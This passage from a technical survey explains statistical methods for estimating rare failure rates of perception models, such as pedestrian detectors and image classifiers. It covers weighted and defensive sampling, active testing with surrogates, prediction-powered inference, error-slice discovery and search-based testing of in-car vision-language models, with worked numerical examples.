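Only about one run in 500 finds any of these failures. The other 499 give an overall rate of around 0.05%, with a typical 95% interval from 0.035% to 0.065%. The interval is calculated from the labelled frames, so it reflects only the kinds of failure in the sample, and it includes the true rate about 70% of the time. In the one run that finds a failure, that failure has a weight of 50 and the estimate jumps to about 5%, which is far too high but keeps the average over all runs correct. The standard error over many runs is 0.22 percentage points, nearly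 three times that of random sampling, but the standard error calculated from a typical run is only 0.008 points.

The interval performs as well as it does only because there are few hidden failures. If there were 9,900 instead of 99, the true failure rate would be 1.04%, but 82% of the runs would still sample none of them and give an estimate of about 0.05%.

The same problem arises with language models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) alters a model so that it fails more often, then considers weighting those failures to estimate how often the original model fails. It notes that any batch of practical size can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces, and uses the weighted estimate only as a cross-check on another method. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), which selects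 risky test situations for robots, advises assessing the gain in precision from the actual weights and outcomes instead of assuming it. This is sensible, but in the example above, the weights of the failures found would show no sign of a problem in 499 runs out of 500.

### Mixing in random draws

The usual protection is to make some of the draws uniform over the whole pool. If a share λ of the draws is uniform and the rest follow the scores s_i, the sampling probability of frame i is

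π_i = (1 − λ) s_i + λ/N

The probability π_i is never below λ/N, so the weight 1/(N π_i) never exceeds 1/λ. If a fifth of the draws are uniform (λ = 0.2), no failure can have a weight above 5. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this method, called defensive sampling, to measure very rare errors in language models. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a similar mixture to certify that control systems rarely fail.

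The cap also limits how much bad scores can increase the standard error. Under random sampling, the variance of the estimate is almost exactly the failure rate divided by n. With the cap, the variance is at most 1/λ times the failure rate divided by n, however misleading the scores are. The standard error is therefore at most about 1/√λ times that of random sampling, or 2.2 times for λ = 0.2 and 1.4 times for λ = 0.5.

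The next table applies this to the example with the 99 safe-looking failures. The last column counts only the uniform draws, which are a random sample by themselves.

| Uniform draws | Largest possible weight | Slice failures found | Runs that find a safe-looking failure | Standard error (points) | Upper bound if uniform draws are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no cap | 40 | 1 in 500 | 0.22 | none |
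| 20% | 5 | 32 | 1 in 47 | 0.068 | 1.49% |
| 50% | 2 | 20 | 1 in 20 | 0.045 | 0.60% |
| All | 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 10 | 0.077 | 0.30% |

Making half the draws uniform halves the number of slice failures found but gives a far more reliable estimate. The safe-looking failures are still hard to find, since even a fully random sample misses all 99 of them nine times out of ten. The tester should record which draws were uniform, because those frames provide an upper bound that doesn't depend on the scores.

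### Tests on image classifiers

The first methods of this kind for neural networks had different aims. Cross Entropy-based Sampling (CES), from 2019, is designed to make the sample resemble the pool. It starts with 30 random images, then repeatedly draws 300 random groups of five and adds the one that brings the sample's pattern of neuron outputs closest to the pool's. Its estimate is the unweighted share of correct answers. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) presented DeepEST, which is designed to find failures instead. By default, DeepEST makes 80% of its draws using a suspicion score and the neighbours of the images labelled so far, and the other 20% uniformly. It corrects the result with Hansen–Hurwitz weights.

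They tested both on five image classifiers with 200 labels at a time. The most accurate network misclassified 95 of 10,000 handwritten digits. Random samples contained 1.9 of these errors on average, CES samples 2.2, and DeepEST samples 44.6 when DeepEST used low confidence as the sign of suspicion. On the two least accurate networks, DeepEST found only two to three times as many failures as random sampling, because failures were already common.

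DeepEST estimated accuracy less precisely than random sampling on all five networks when it was guided by confidence alone, with a mean squared error 1.2 to 7.2 times as high. A version that combined confidence with distance from the training images had a lower error than random sampling on three of the five networks, including the two most accurate, but found fewer failures. Each error figure comes from only 30 repetitions, which is too few to measure the error of an estimator whose worst results are rare.

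*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight sampling techniques on nine image classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles. The table shows the average number of failures found in 200 labelled images for three digit classifiers with accuracies of 90–95%. Confidence again guided the sampling.

| Technique | How it picks images | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
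| SRS | at random | 14.6 |
| CES | to resemble the pool | 15.6 |
| GBS | next label goes where it should reduce the variance most | 28.2 |
| SSRS | strata with Neyman quotas based on the spread of the scores | 38.4 |
| 2-UPS | stratum by total score, then a random image in it | 69.5 |
| SUPS | in proportion to the score | 69.8 |
| RHC-S | one per random group, in proportion to the score | 70.6 |
| DeepEST | by score and by images already drawn, plus uniform draws | 80.5 |

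Most of the techniques estimated accuracy about as well as random sampling. The stratified method, SSRS, was among the best three in 22 of 24 comparisons of precision. DeepEST and 2-UPS were clearly worse. The estimates from 2-UPS jumped whenever it drew an image that the network had misclassified with high confidence, which is the danger described above. On two digit classifiers, its error was even larger with 800 labels than with 50, perhaps because a larger sample is more likely to include such an image.

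The choice of score mattered as much as the choice of sampling technique. Drawing digit images in proportion to the score found 70 failures when the score was based on confidence, but only 25 when it measured how unusual an image's activations were. With an object detector, the tester needs a score for the whole frame, because a pedestrian the detector missed has no score of its own.

Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) focused on estimation in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*. They chose all images in one round because companies usually contract out labelling as a single job. To predict whether a model's answer on each image was correct, they used the model's own confidence or that of a stronger model. A clustering program sorted the images into ten strata by this prediction. They then estimated the accuracy of CLIP, a model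 that matches images with text, on a range of classification tasks.

Stratifying with proportional allocation was never less precise than random sampling. There was no gain on one dataset of game-like scenes, a gain of about fivefold on photographs of cars, and about tenfold on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of everyday objects. With a tenfold gain, 100 labels give the same precision as 1,000 randomly sampled ones. Neyman allocation was sometimes more precise than proportional allocation and sometimes less precise than random sampling. In one dataset, it gave too few labels to the images on which the model was most confident, although the model made a fair number of errors there.

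Correcting the predictions to match real accuracy removed this problem, but Fogliato and colleagues used half of each dataset to do it, and a tester on a small budget doesn't have the labels for that. They recommend proportional allocation by default, and caution with Neyman allocation when the test images may differ from the training images.

Proportional allocation is a safe default, but it helps very little with rare failures. It removes only the variance that comes from differences between strata, which is 4% of the total in the example pool because even in the worst stratum 95% of frames are free of failures. The tenfold gain on CIFAR-10 required predictions that could tell most right answers from wrong ones. For rare failures, the gain has to come from unequal allocation, which depends on good guesses about the failure rates.

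Later tests also gave mixed results. In a replication that left out CES, Asgari and colleagues tested 13 selection strategies on 17 models that classify computer code and found that only some of the results from vision held. Uncertainty scores were good at finding failures early, while scores based on the models' internal activations gave more dependable accuracy estimates. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) reports that quotas based on automatic scores can help or harm, and attributes the harm to strata that get too few labels while their results are still uncertain. CES and DeepEST also did worse than diverse selection in a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, but that comparison used unweighted accuracy, which is bound to be an underestimate for DeepEST.

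All these experiments concern average accuracy, and nearly all the networks failed on at least one image in a hundred. When the failure rate is one in 1,700, as in the example pool, a single failure with a large weight affects the result far more, so the published gains are not a reliable guide to the gains at that rate.

### When the operating conditions change

A tester can reweight stratified results for a different mix of conditions, which a single overall figure doesn't allow. Suppose the slice makes up 3% of what a taxi fleet working mostly in the evening encounters, instead of 1%. The same labels then give an estimate of 0.03 × 5% + 0.97 × 0.01%, or 0.16%, nearly three times the rate in the original pool. The tester needs no new labels, but does need the correct shares for the fleet.

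In medical imaging, the mix of cases in a test set can matter a lot. In a screening programme where 0.6% of people have cancer, 1,000 random scans contain about six cancers, too few to measure how well a program detects them. Researchers often use an enriched test set instead, with a much higher share of cancers than a clinic would see. Suppose a set has 500 scans with cancer and 500 without, and the program classifies 90% of each correctly. Its sensitivity (the medical name for recall) and its specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears) are both 90%.

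The program marks 450 scans with cancer and 50 without, so 90% of its alarms are right. This share is the positive predictive value, called precision in detection. But among 10,000 people screened, 60 have cancer and 9,940 don't. The program marks 54 of those with cancer and 994 of those without, so only 54 of its 1,048 alarms, or about 5%, are right. The enriched set was a sound way to measure sensitivity and specificity, but its positive predictive value applies to a population in which half the people have cancer.

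Correcting for prevalence assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one setting to another, but they often change. Suppose the program detects 98% of large tumours and 60% of small ones, and four fifths of the cancers in the test set are large because the researchers collected them from a hospital that treats advanced disease. The measured sensitivity is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 90%. If only 30% of the cancers found in screening are large, the sensitivity there is about 71%. Specificity can also fall if the healthy scans in the test set are unusually clear and the clinic sees many harmless lumps that look like tumours.

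This problem is called spectrum bias. Weighting can correct it if the researchers recorded the size of each tumour, know the mix of sizes in the screening programme and have enough cases of every size. Weighting can't help if they picked clear examples by hand, because nobody then knows how likely a less obvious case was to be included.

Likewise, the 5% miss rate in the night slice holds for another city only if pedestrians there are hidden to about the same degree.

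## Letting earlier labels and other models guide the sampling

A tester who fixes the sampling probabilities in advance has to guess where the detector fails, and may learn from the first few hundred labels that the guess was poor. In active testing, the tester uses the labels collected so far to choose the next image. Nguyen, Ramanan and Fowlkes proposed the idea in 2018 for datasets with unreliable labels, only some of which people could check. In *Active Testing* (2021), Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues turned it into a general method for unlabelled pools. They point out that selective checking introduces substantial bias, which the earlier work did not acknowledge, and they use weights to correct for it.

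### The active testing loop

The method relies on a surrogate, a second model that predicts the labels of images that nobody has labelled yet. It also needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the detector is on an image. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Train the surrogate, for example on the detector's training data.
2. Use it to predict the detector's loss on every unlabelled image in the pool.
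3. Draw one image with a probability proportional to its predicted loss, and record that probability.
4. Have a person label the image, and calculate the true loss.
5. Retrain the surrogate with the new label, and repeat from step 2 until the label budget runs out.
6. Estimate the average loss over the pool from the weighted losses of the labelled images.

If the loss is 1 for a frame with a critical failure and 0 for any other frame, the average loss is the failure rate, and a frame's predicted loss is the predicted probability that it contains a critical failure.

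Repeating step 2 for each of 1,000 labels in a pool of a million frames would take a billion predictions, so testers often retrain less frequently. In one experiment with 1,000 labels, Kossen and colleagues retrained the surrogate 12 times.

The weights for fixed sampling probabilities don't work here, because the probabilities change as labels arrive and a labelled image does not return to the pool. The levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE), which Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth published in 2021, allows for both. Let N be the number of images in the pool, M the number of labels, L_m the loss on the mth image drawn, and q_m the probability with which the tester drew it from the images still unlabelled. The estimate is

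(1/M) Σ v_m L_m

with the weights

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1]

Before the mth draw, N − m + 1 images are left. If the tester picks one uniformly at random, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. An image with a higher probability of being drawn gets a weight below 1.

In a hypothetical pool of four frames, A to D, only A contains a failure, so the true failure rate is 25%. The tester can label two frames. For the first draw, the surrogate gives A a probability of 0.4 and the other three 0.2 each. If the first frame is clean, the retrained surrogate raises A's probability to 0.5 for the second draw.

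| Outcome | Chance | Weight of A | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comes first | 40% | 0.75 | 37.5% |
| A comes second | 30% | 0.67 | 33.3% |
| A does not come up | 30% | none | 0% |

The estimates average 0.4 × 37.5% + 0.3 × 33.3%, which is exactly 25%. Their standard error is 16 percentage points, compared with 25 for two frames drawn at random. As with fixed probabilities, the average is still correct if the surrogate is poor, but the estimate is much less precise. If the surrogate assigns A a probability of 0.1 at both draws, the standard error is 54 points.

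Just before the mth draw, the tester knows the losses of the labelled images and is missing only the total loss of the others. The loss of the next image divided by its probability of being drawn, L_m/q_m, is an unbiased estimate of that missing total. Adding the known losses and dividing by N gives an unbiased estimate of the average loss, whatever happened in earlier draws. LURE is a weighted average of these M estimates, so it is unbiased too. It gives more weight to the later estimates, for which more of the total is already known.

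### How strongly to favour suspicious images

If the tester knew every image's loss beforehand and sampled images in proportion to their losses, a single label would give the exact average, because the weight would cancel the differences in loss. Kossen and colleagues therefore use the surrogate's predicted loss instead. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) explains why this isn't the best choice when the loss is uncertain. The variance of the estimate depends on the squared loss, so the sampling probability should be proportional to the square root of the expected squared loss. For a loss of 0 or 1, this is the square root of the predicted probability of failure, which leads to Neyman allocation.

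The difference is large in the example pool, where the failure rate is 5% in the night slice and 0.01% elsewhere. Suppose the surrogate predicts both rates exactly. Sampling in proportion to the failure probability then puts about 835 of 1,000 labels in the night slice. The standard error of the overall rate is 0.077 percentage points, the same as with random sampling and twice as large as with Neyman allocation.

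The median squared error, a common measure and the main one reported by both Kossen and colleagues and Ashouritaklimi and colleagues, would hide this because it is the middle value over many repetitions. With 835 labels in the slice, 98% of runs find no failure outside it, and the estimate is typically off by only 0.01 points. The median squared error is more than thirty times smaller than with random sampling. But the other 2% of runs overestimate the failure rate so badly that the standard error is no better than with random sampling. Someone who runs the test once can't tell which kind of run it was, except that an estimate ten times higher than expected should raise suspicion.

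With this caveat, the published savings are considerable. Kossen and colleagues tested image classifiers on three datasets of small images, with pools of 1,000 images. Their surrogates were ensembles, which are groups of networks with the same design but different random starting values. They needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the two easier datasets and about half as many on the hardest. To keep the weights bounded, they gave every image at least a fifth of its probability under random sampling. The classifiers were wrong on about 6–22% of images, so these results are weak evidence for similar savings on failures that occur in one frame out of 1,700.

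Whether the estimates improved on random sampling depended on the surrogate. When Kossen and colleagues used a classifier of clothing pictures as its own surrogate, the estimates were worse than with random sampling, because the classifier assigned high confidence to many of its wrong answers. A random forest, a much simpler model built from many decision trees, gave the best results although it was not noticeably more accurate. It worked because it made different mistakes, and a surrogate's predictions only have to differ from those of the model under test where that model is wrong.

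### Adaptive sampling for recall and F1

Marchant and Rubinstein estimate recall by dividing the estimated number of detected objects by the estimated number of objects present, using the same weighted sample for both estimates. In their method, adaptive importance sampling, the tester draws a batch of images with the current sampling probabilities, records each image's importance weight, has the batch labelled, and updates the probabilities for the next batch. They recommend small batches because frequent updates tend to make the estimate more precise.

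Suppose 500 of 1,000 labels go to tagged frames, which make up 2.5% of a pool, and the other 500 to the rest. The tagged frames have a weight of 0.05 and the others 1.95. Among the tagged frames, 200 show a partly hidden pedestrian and the detector finds 180 of them. Among the others, 10 show one and the detector finds all 10. The estimated recall is

(180 × 0.05 + 10 × 1.95) / (200 × 0.05 + 10 × 1.95) = 28.5 / 29.5 = 96.6%

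Without weights, the estimate would be 190/210, or 90.5%. If the detector had missed one of the 10 pedestrians in untagged frames, the weighted estimate would fall to 90.0%, so it depends heavily on a few frames with large weights.

The same approach works for other measures built from averages. The F1 score combines recall and precision into one number:

F1 = 2 × detected objects / (2 × detected objects + missed objects + false alarms)

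The tester again estimates the top and bottom of the fraction separately. The ratio of these two unbiased estimates is biased, but Marchant and Rubinstein prove that it converges to the true value as the number of labels grows.

The formula for the variance of a ratio also gives the ideal probability of sampling each image for labelling. For recall G, with at most one pedestrian per frame, this probability is proportional to a factor times the square root of the chance that the frame contains a pedestrian. The factor is 1 − G if the detector reported a pedestrian and G if it did not, which makes it 0.05 or 0.95 at a recall of 95%. A frame with no detection and a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a pedestrian should then have almost two thirds of the sampling probability of a frame with a detection that is 90% likely to be right.

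Marchant and Rubinstein designed the method for extremely imbalanced problems, such as finding matching records in large databases. They report that it was better than or comparable with existing methods in six of seven test cases. The method still needs a model that predicts which frames contain the object, which is hard to build for pedestrians that detectors tend to miss.

### Filling in the missing losses

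Weighted estimates have two weaknesses that a better surrogate can't repair afterwards. An image drawn early keeps the weight from an untrained surrogate, and a single mislabelled image with a large weight can spoil the result. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, avoid both by dropping the weights. They use the labels only to train the surrogate, then average its predicted loss over the whole pool:

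estimate = (1/N) Σ (predicted loss on image i)

An active surrogate estimator doesn't require random draws, so the tester can pick the image that should help most. The selection rule, called XWED, favours images on which different versions of the surrogate disagree in ways that affect the predicted loss. Disagreement suggests that the surrogate can still learn something from the image, whereas all versions would give similarly uncertain predictions for an image too blurred to interpret.

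The tester gives up unbiasedness. If the surrogate is wrong about some kind of image, the estimate is wrong too, and no weighting corrects it. Kossen and colleagues calculated that, in one experiment, the limited size of the pool and the surrogate's basic design together accounted for less than 0.04% of the error, so nearly all of it depended on how well the surrogate had learned.

That experiment simulated a detector encountering something new. The team trained a digit classifier on 2,000 handwritten digits with no sevens, then estimated its average loss on a pool of 60,000 digits that included sevens at their normal rate. They trained the surrogate on the same data and retrained it as labels came in. Over 100 runs, the active surrogate estimator had a lower mean squared error than random sampling or LURE. LURE's error occasionally jumped when it drew an ambiguous or mislabelled digit. XWED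 mostly chose sevens at first, then moved on to other digits once the surrogate had learned how badly the classifier handled sevens. Sampling by predicted loss kept choosing almost only sevens, which taught the surrogate little about the other digits.

The result is encouraging, but the task was much easier than finding rare failures. About one digit in ten is a seven, so even random sampling would have found several among the first 50 labels. The sevens also stood out because the initial training data for the classifier and the surrogate contained none. When the team did not retrain the surrogate, neither active method beat random sampling. If only one frame in 1,700 contains a failure, an evaluator might have to label many frames before finding a first example for the surrogate to learn from.

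In another experiment, a fixed surrogate that used no test labels estimated the losses of three image classifiers more accurately than LURE did with up to 50 labels. The surrogate had already learned from 40,000 training images like those in the pool. Relying on such an estimate is a concern in a safety test, because it would have been the same whatever the test labels were.

Small errors in the surrogate also matter far more when failures are rare. Suppose the surrogate correctly predicts a 5% failure rate in the example pool's night slice but predicts 0.1% elsewhere, where the true rate is 0.01%. The estimate is then 0.15%, two and a half times the true overall rate. Telling 0.1% from 0.01% takes thousands of labels from outside the slice, and with that many labels the tester could use an ordinary weighted estimate. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues show that a poor surrogate can do badly even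 on ordinary data. On a dataset of biological networks, an active surrogate estimator with a simple linear model as its surrogate had a median squared error of 0.032, about 80 times that of random sampling. The estimator beat random sampling when it used a random forest instead.

### Predictions as a correction

Prediction-powered inference, from a 2023 paper of that name by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, uses a model's predictions without relying on them to be right. The tester runs a second model, called a proxy, over the whole pool and treats its outputs as if they were labels. This gives a predicted loss for every image. The tester then labels a random sample and compares the sample's average predicted loss with the pool's. The difference shows whether the sample happened to be harder or easier than the pool:

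estimate = average true loss in sample − λ × (average predicted loss in sample − average predicted loss in pool)

Suppose the labels show failures in 7% of the sampled frames, and the proxy predicts failures in 8% of the sample but only 6% of the pool. The sample is then probably harder than the pool. With λ = 1, the estimate is 7% − (8% − 6%), or 5%. With λ = 0.5, a more cautious correction, it is 6%.

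The term in brackets is zero on average over many samples, even if the proxy is poor, so subtracting it doesn't bias the estimate. Statisticians call such a term a control variate. It helps if it rises and falls with the error of the uncorrected estimate. Let ρ be the correlation between the uncorrected estimate and the control variate. With the best λ, the variance falls to

(1 − ρ²) × variance of the uncorrected estimate

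A correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance to 19% of its original value, which is equivalent to having five times as many labels, while a correlation of 0.5 reduces it only to 75%. A badly chosen λ can increase the variance.

A high correlation is hard to reach when failures are rare. Suppose the proxy for the example pool is a second detector that flags every frame where it reports a pedestrian the first detector did not report. It flags 360 of the 599 critical failures and wrongly flags 1,000 of the other 999,401 frames. Even this good detector, which wrongly flags only one frame in a thousand, produces almost three false flags for every true one. The correlation is 0.4, so the best λ, about 0.26, reduces the variance by only 16%. With λ = 0.5 the reduction is 3%, and with λ = 1 the variance doubles.

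The tester gains more by using the same flags to decide which frames to label. Treating flagged and unflagged frames as two strata with Neyman allocation reduces the variance by 57%, if the tester can guess each stratum's failure rate well enough to set the quotas.

### Prediction-Powered Active Testing

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combine both uses of predictions. Their method, Prediction-Powered Active Testing (PPAT), applies the LURE weights to what remains of each loss after the correction:

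estimate = (1/M) Σ v_m × [L_m − λ × (P_m − P̄)]

P_m is the loss the proxy predicts for the mth image, and P̄ is the average predicted loss over the pool. With λ = 0, this is plain LURE. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, and the (1 − ρ²) factor again applies relative to LURE with the same sampling probabilities.

The sampling rule changes as well. An image no longer deserves a label merely because its loss is probably high, since the proxy may already account for that. The tester draws image i with a probability proportional to

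√ E[(L_i − λ × (P_i − P̄))²]

where a surrogate separate from the proxy supplies the expected value. This favours images whose loss the surrogate cannot predict or expects to differ from the proxy's correction. A small share of uniform draws keeps every probability above zero. The tester can set λ to 1 or 0.5, or estimate it from the labels, which introduces a small bias that disappears as the labels accumulate.

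The experiments used 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions on four tables of numerical data and three collections of small pictures. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, where the goal was to estimate the classifier's average loss with 90% confidence intervals. It includes active statistical inference, an earlier method by Zrnic and Candès (2024) that also combines predictions with unequal sampling.

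| Method | Median squared error | Intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.0013 | 83% |
| LURE | 0.0025 | 68% |
| Active surrogate estimator | 0.0026 | no interval available |
| Active statistical inference | 0.00010 | 98% |
| PPAT, λ = 1 | 0.00017 | 90% |
| PPAT, λ = 0.5 | 0.00010 | 90% |

PPAT's median squared error was between a thirteenth and an eighth of random sampling's, and its intervals covered the true value at the stated rate. Active statistical inference was just as precise, but its intervals were wider than necessary. LURE did worse than random sampling on the image datasets, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly, but on the biological networks its error was a small fraction of random sampling's.

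Using the proxy alone, with randomly drawn images, gave better estimates than both random sampling and LURE, and adding the new sampling rule improved them further. The minor exceptions were that PPAT with λ = 1 was only about as good as random sampling on the most varied image collection, and that active surrogate estimators were sometimes more precise when there were very few labels.

None of these experiments involved rare failures. They measured average loss, to which nearly every image contributes. A critical failure rate is the average of a value that is 0 for almost every image and 1 for the few critical failures. A proxy that is excellent for estimating average loss may therefore help little in estimating this rate, as the example with the two detectors shows.

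### Labelling regions instead of whole images

Most research on active testing concerns models that give one answer per image. *MetaAT* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends active testing to object detection and to segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. Labelling a whole street scene for these tasks is slow, so people label only selected regions of an image.

The tester can treat each region as a member of the pool without changing the weights. Cutting each 1,920 by 1,080 pixel frame into 32 equal regions turns a million frames into 32 million regions. The example pool has at most 599 critical failures, so at most about one region in 53,000 contains one. If labelling a region costs 1/32 as much as labelling a frame, random sampling finds as many failures as before for the same money. The gain has to come from a surrogate that identifies the suspicious parts of a frame, so that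 labellers can skip regions such as the sky.

With this grid, about half of all pedestrians who measure 50 by 100 pixels would cross a region's edge, so the tester needs a rule that assigns each pedestrian to one region, such as the one that contains the centre of the true box. Labellers also need to see the area around each region. The tester can use sampled regions to estimate how many pedestrians the detector misses in total, but not how many frames contain at least one miss, unless the tester knows how often several misses occur in the same frame. A failure rate defined per frame may therefore still require labels for whole frames.

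### When the surrogate misses the same pedestrians

All these methods depend on a second model to choose what to label or to correct the result. For missed pedestrians, the obvious choice is another detector, which tends to miss the same people. In the previous example, the second detector flags 1,360 frames, of which 360 contain a critical failure. In the other 239 failures, both detectors miss the pedestrian, and nothing distinguishes these frames from the rest of the pool.

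Suppose the loop puts 800 of 1,000 labels in the flagged frames and spreads the other 200 over the remaining frames. The tester finds about 212 failures, which is very useful to an engineer who wants to repair the detector. In 20 runs out of 21, however, the sample contains no failures that both detectors missed. The estimated failure rate is then 0.036%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.033% to 0.039%, well below the true rate of 0.06%. In the remaining run, the sample includes a shared miss, whose large weight raises the estimate above 0.5%. The interval is then wide enough to include the true rate, so a nominal 95% interval includes it in only about 5% of runs.

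Retraining does not solve this quickly, because the surrogate can learn about shared misses only from a labelled example, and at this rate finding the first one takes about 21,000 labels on average. Until then, every clean label from an unflagged frame reinforces the surrogate's prediction that such frames are safe. About one in five random samples of 1,000 frames would contain a shared miss, which is still a poor rate but more than four times that of surrogate-guided samples of the same size.

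Kossen and colleagues recommend surrogates that differ from the model under test, and their results support this. On one image dataset, a classifier's own confidence underestimated the loss on some images by orders of magnitude, and an ensemble identified most but not all of these errors. The ensemble's members shared a design and training data, so they could still miss the same errors. A surrogate that uses other information, such as a laser scanner's distance measurements, seems a better candidate for pedestrians who show up poorly on camera. The tester can learn whether it catches the detector's misses only from frames that neither model selected.

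### Confidence intervals with few failures

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues prove that the distribution of their estimate approaches a normal distribution as the number of labels grows, which justifies the usual interval of the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. The proof doesn't establish how many labels are enough, and they leave guarantees for small labelling budgets to future work.

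When failures are rare, even plain random sampling needs many labels before the usual 95% interval is reliable. With 1,000 random labels from the example pool, the interval contains the true failure rate only 45% of the time. Nearly all the samples whose intervals miss it contain no failures, which gives the interval zero width. The interval contains the true rate 80% of the time with 5,000 labels and about 95% of the time with 50,000, when the sample has about 30 failures.

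A proxy can make this problem harder to notice. One of five random samples of 1,000 frames contains neither a critical failure nor a frame that the second detector flagged. Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 then gives an estimate of 0.136%, which is the share of the pool that the second detector flagged. This is more than twice the true rate, yet the interval has zero width because every sampled frame has the same corrected loss.

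Other recent work hasn't yet removed the difficulty. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) calculated intervals for LURE by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the labelled one. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues object that this treats the draws as independent, although each depended on the ones before. Resampling also can't produce a failure that the original sample lacks. Sfyraki and Wang (2026) give guarantees for limited numbers of labels, but for images that arrive one at a time rather than images chosen from a pool.

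As with fixed sampling probabilities, a guarantee has to come from the uniform draws alone. The tester should fix the number of uniform draws before starting the loop, and can then use the surrogate to choose the remaining images.

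## Searching for failures, and what an empty search shows

Once a tester has set aside enough random draws for an estimate or a guarantee, they can use the remaining labels only to find failures. They then need no sampling probabilities or weights, and can always label the image on which the system looks most likely to fail. However, a search that finds nothing is poor evidence that the system is safe.

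### Ranking images by uncertainty

The simplest search sorts the pool by how uncertain the network's output is and starts labelling from the top. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, proposed a score for image classifiers that testers still use. If the classifier gives class i a probability of p_i, the score is

1 − Σ p_i²

This is the chance that two classes drawn at random with these probabilities differ. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The following three-class example comes from the paper.

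| Image | Probabilities | Score | Order of labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.64 | 1 |
| A | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.62 | 2 |
| C | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.54 | 3 |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.34 | 4 |

Feng and colleagues scored each ranking from 0, if all the misclassified images come last, to 1, if they all come first. A random order scores about 0.5. On 10,000 handwritten digits, ranking by DeepGini scored 0.984, while rankings by neuron coverage and related criteria scored between 0.02 and 0.66.

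The ranking works only if the network is uncertain where it is wrong, since an image that it misclassifies with high confidence goes to the bottom of the list. This is a serious limitation for missed pedestrians, because the search favours those the detector almost found over those it missed completely. For a single candidate box with a pedestrian probability of p, the score is 2p(1 − p). A candidate at 0.45, just below a threshold of 0.5, scores 0.495 and goes near the top. A candidate around a barely visible pedestrian at 0.02 scores about 0.04, the same as any bin or shadow at 0.02.

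### Finding groups of errors

An engineer with a list of individual failures still has to work out what they have in common. Error-slice discovery automates this by looking for combinations of conditions in which the system does badly. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) used an image-capable GPT model to propose attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, such as the object's visibility or the scene's clutter. The model then tagged every image for each attribute.

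A program searches combinations of tags, starting with single tags and adding one at a time. It drops any combination with fewer than 10 images without extending it, because adding a tag can't make the group larger. A remaining combination counts as an error slice if performance on it is at least 0.2 below the overall average.

Chen and colleagues tested four detectors on cars and pedestrians from KITTI. They defined slices by combinations of three tags, measured performance by average IoU, and found between 2,014 and 4,808 error slices for each detector. The worst tenth of the slices overlapped by 86% on average between detectors, which is further evidence that a second detector shares many of the first one's weaknesses.

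With so many combinations, some will look bad by chance. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of images. A group of 10 images unrelated to the cause of the errors will still contain three or more errors 7% of the time. Among 10,000 such groups, about 700 would have a measured accuracy of 70% or less. The tester therefore has to check a suspicious slice on new images before treating it as a weakness.

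Two results suggest that many of the slices were real weaknesses. Chen and colleagues predicted further error slices, which might not have been found in the original images, by replacing one tag in each of several known slices with a similar tag. One detector, YOLOv8, performed 64.6% worse on these predicted slices than overall. They also trained another detector further on 500 images chosen from its worst slices. Its mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, rose from 0.651 to 0.683, compared with 0.655 after training on 500 random images.

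The method needs images that are already labelled, and its minimum of 10 images per slice excludes the rarest conditions. A random sample of 1,000 frames from the example pool would contain only about ten partly hidden pedestrians at night on average, so the program would drop this slice in nearly half of all samples.

### Searching among generated scenes

A tester who generates images by computer can search for failures without labelling the images by hand, because the settings used to create each image also supply the right answers. Sorokin and Friedl (2026) did this in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*. They tested systems that answer questions about images of a car's interior, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt and which way a baby seat is facing.

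Each scene starts as a list of settings for the driver, the light, any child and any luggage. A rendering program turns the settings into an image, and the system under test answers the questions. A genetic algorithm then favours scenes that produced wrong answers and that differ from earlier scenes. It creates new scenes by changing single settings or combining the settings of two scenes, and repeats the process until time runs out.

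The next table compares this search with random scene generation. A scene is a failure if at least one answer is wrong, and a serious failure if the weighted score is 0.8 or lower, for example because two safety-related answers are wrong.

| System | Failures, random | Failures, search | Serious failures, random | Serious failures, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 71.7% | 88.2% | 1.8% | 10.5% |
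| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 38.2% | 60.0% | 1.5% | 15.2% |
| BMW prototype | 37.2% | 66.5% | 5.7% | 20.8% |
| BMW prototype, lighter version | 30.0% | 61.7% | 2.3% | 14.2% |

A small open model, MoonDream2, failed on every scene with either method. For the other systems, the search helped most in finding serious failures, which were rare in random scenes.

Generated images can cause errors that real images would not. To check for this, the team rebuilt 53 of the scenes in a real car, with three people as drivers and a doll as the baby. Three other people confirmed that all 53 photographs matched their rendered versions. The lighter BMW prototype was right about both versions or wrong about both in 89% of comparisons. The answers often differed for luggage partly hidden behind the front seats and for a black belt on a black shirt.

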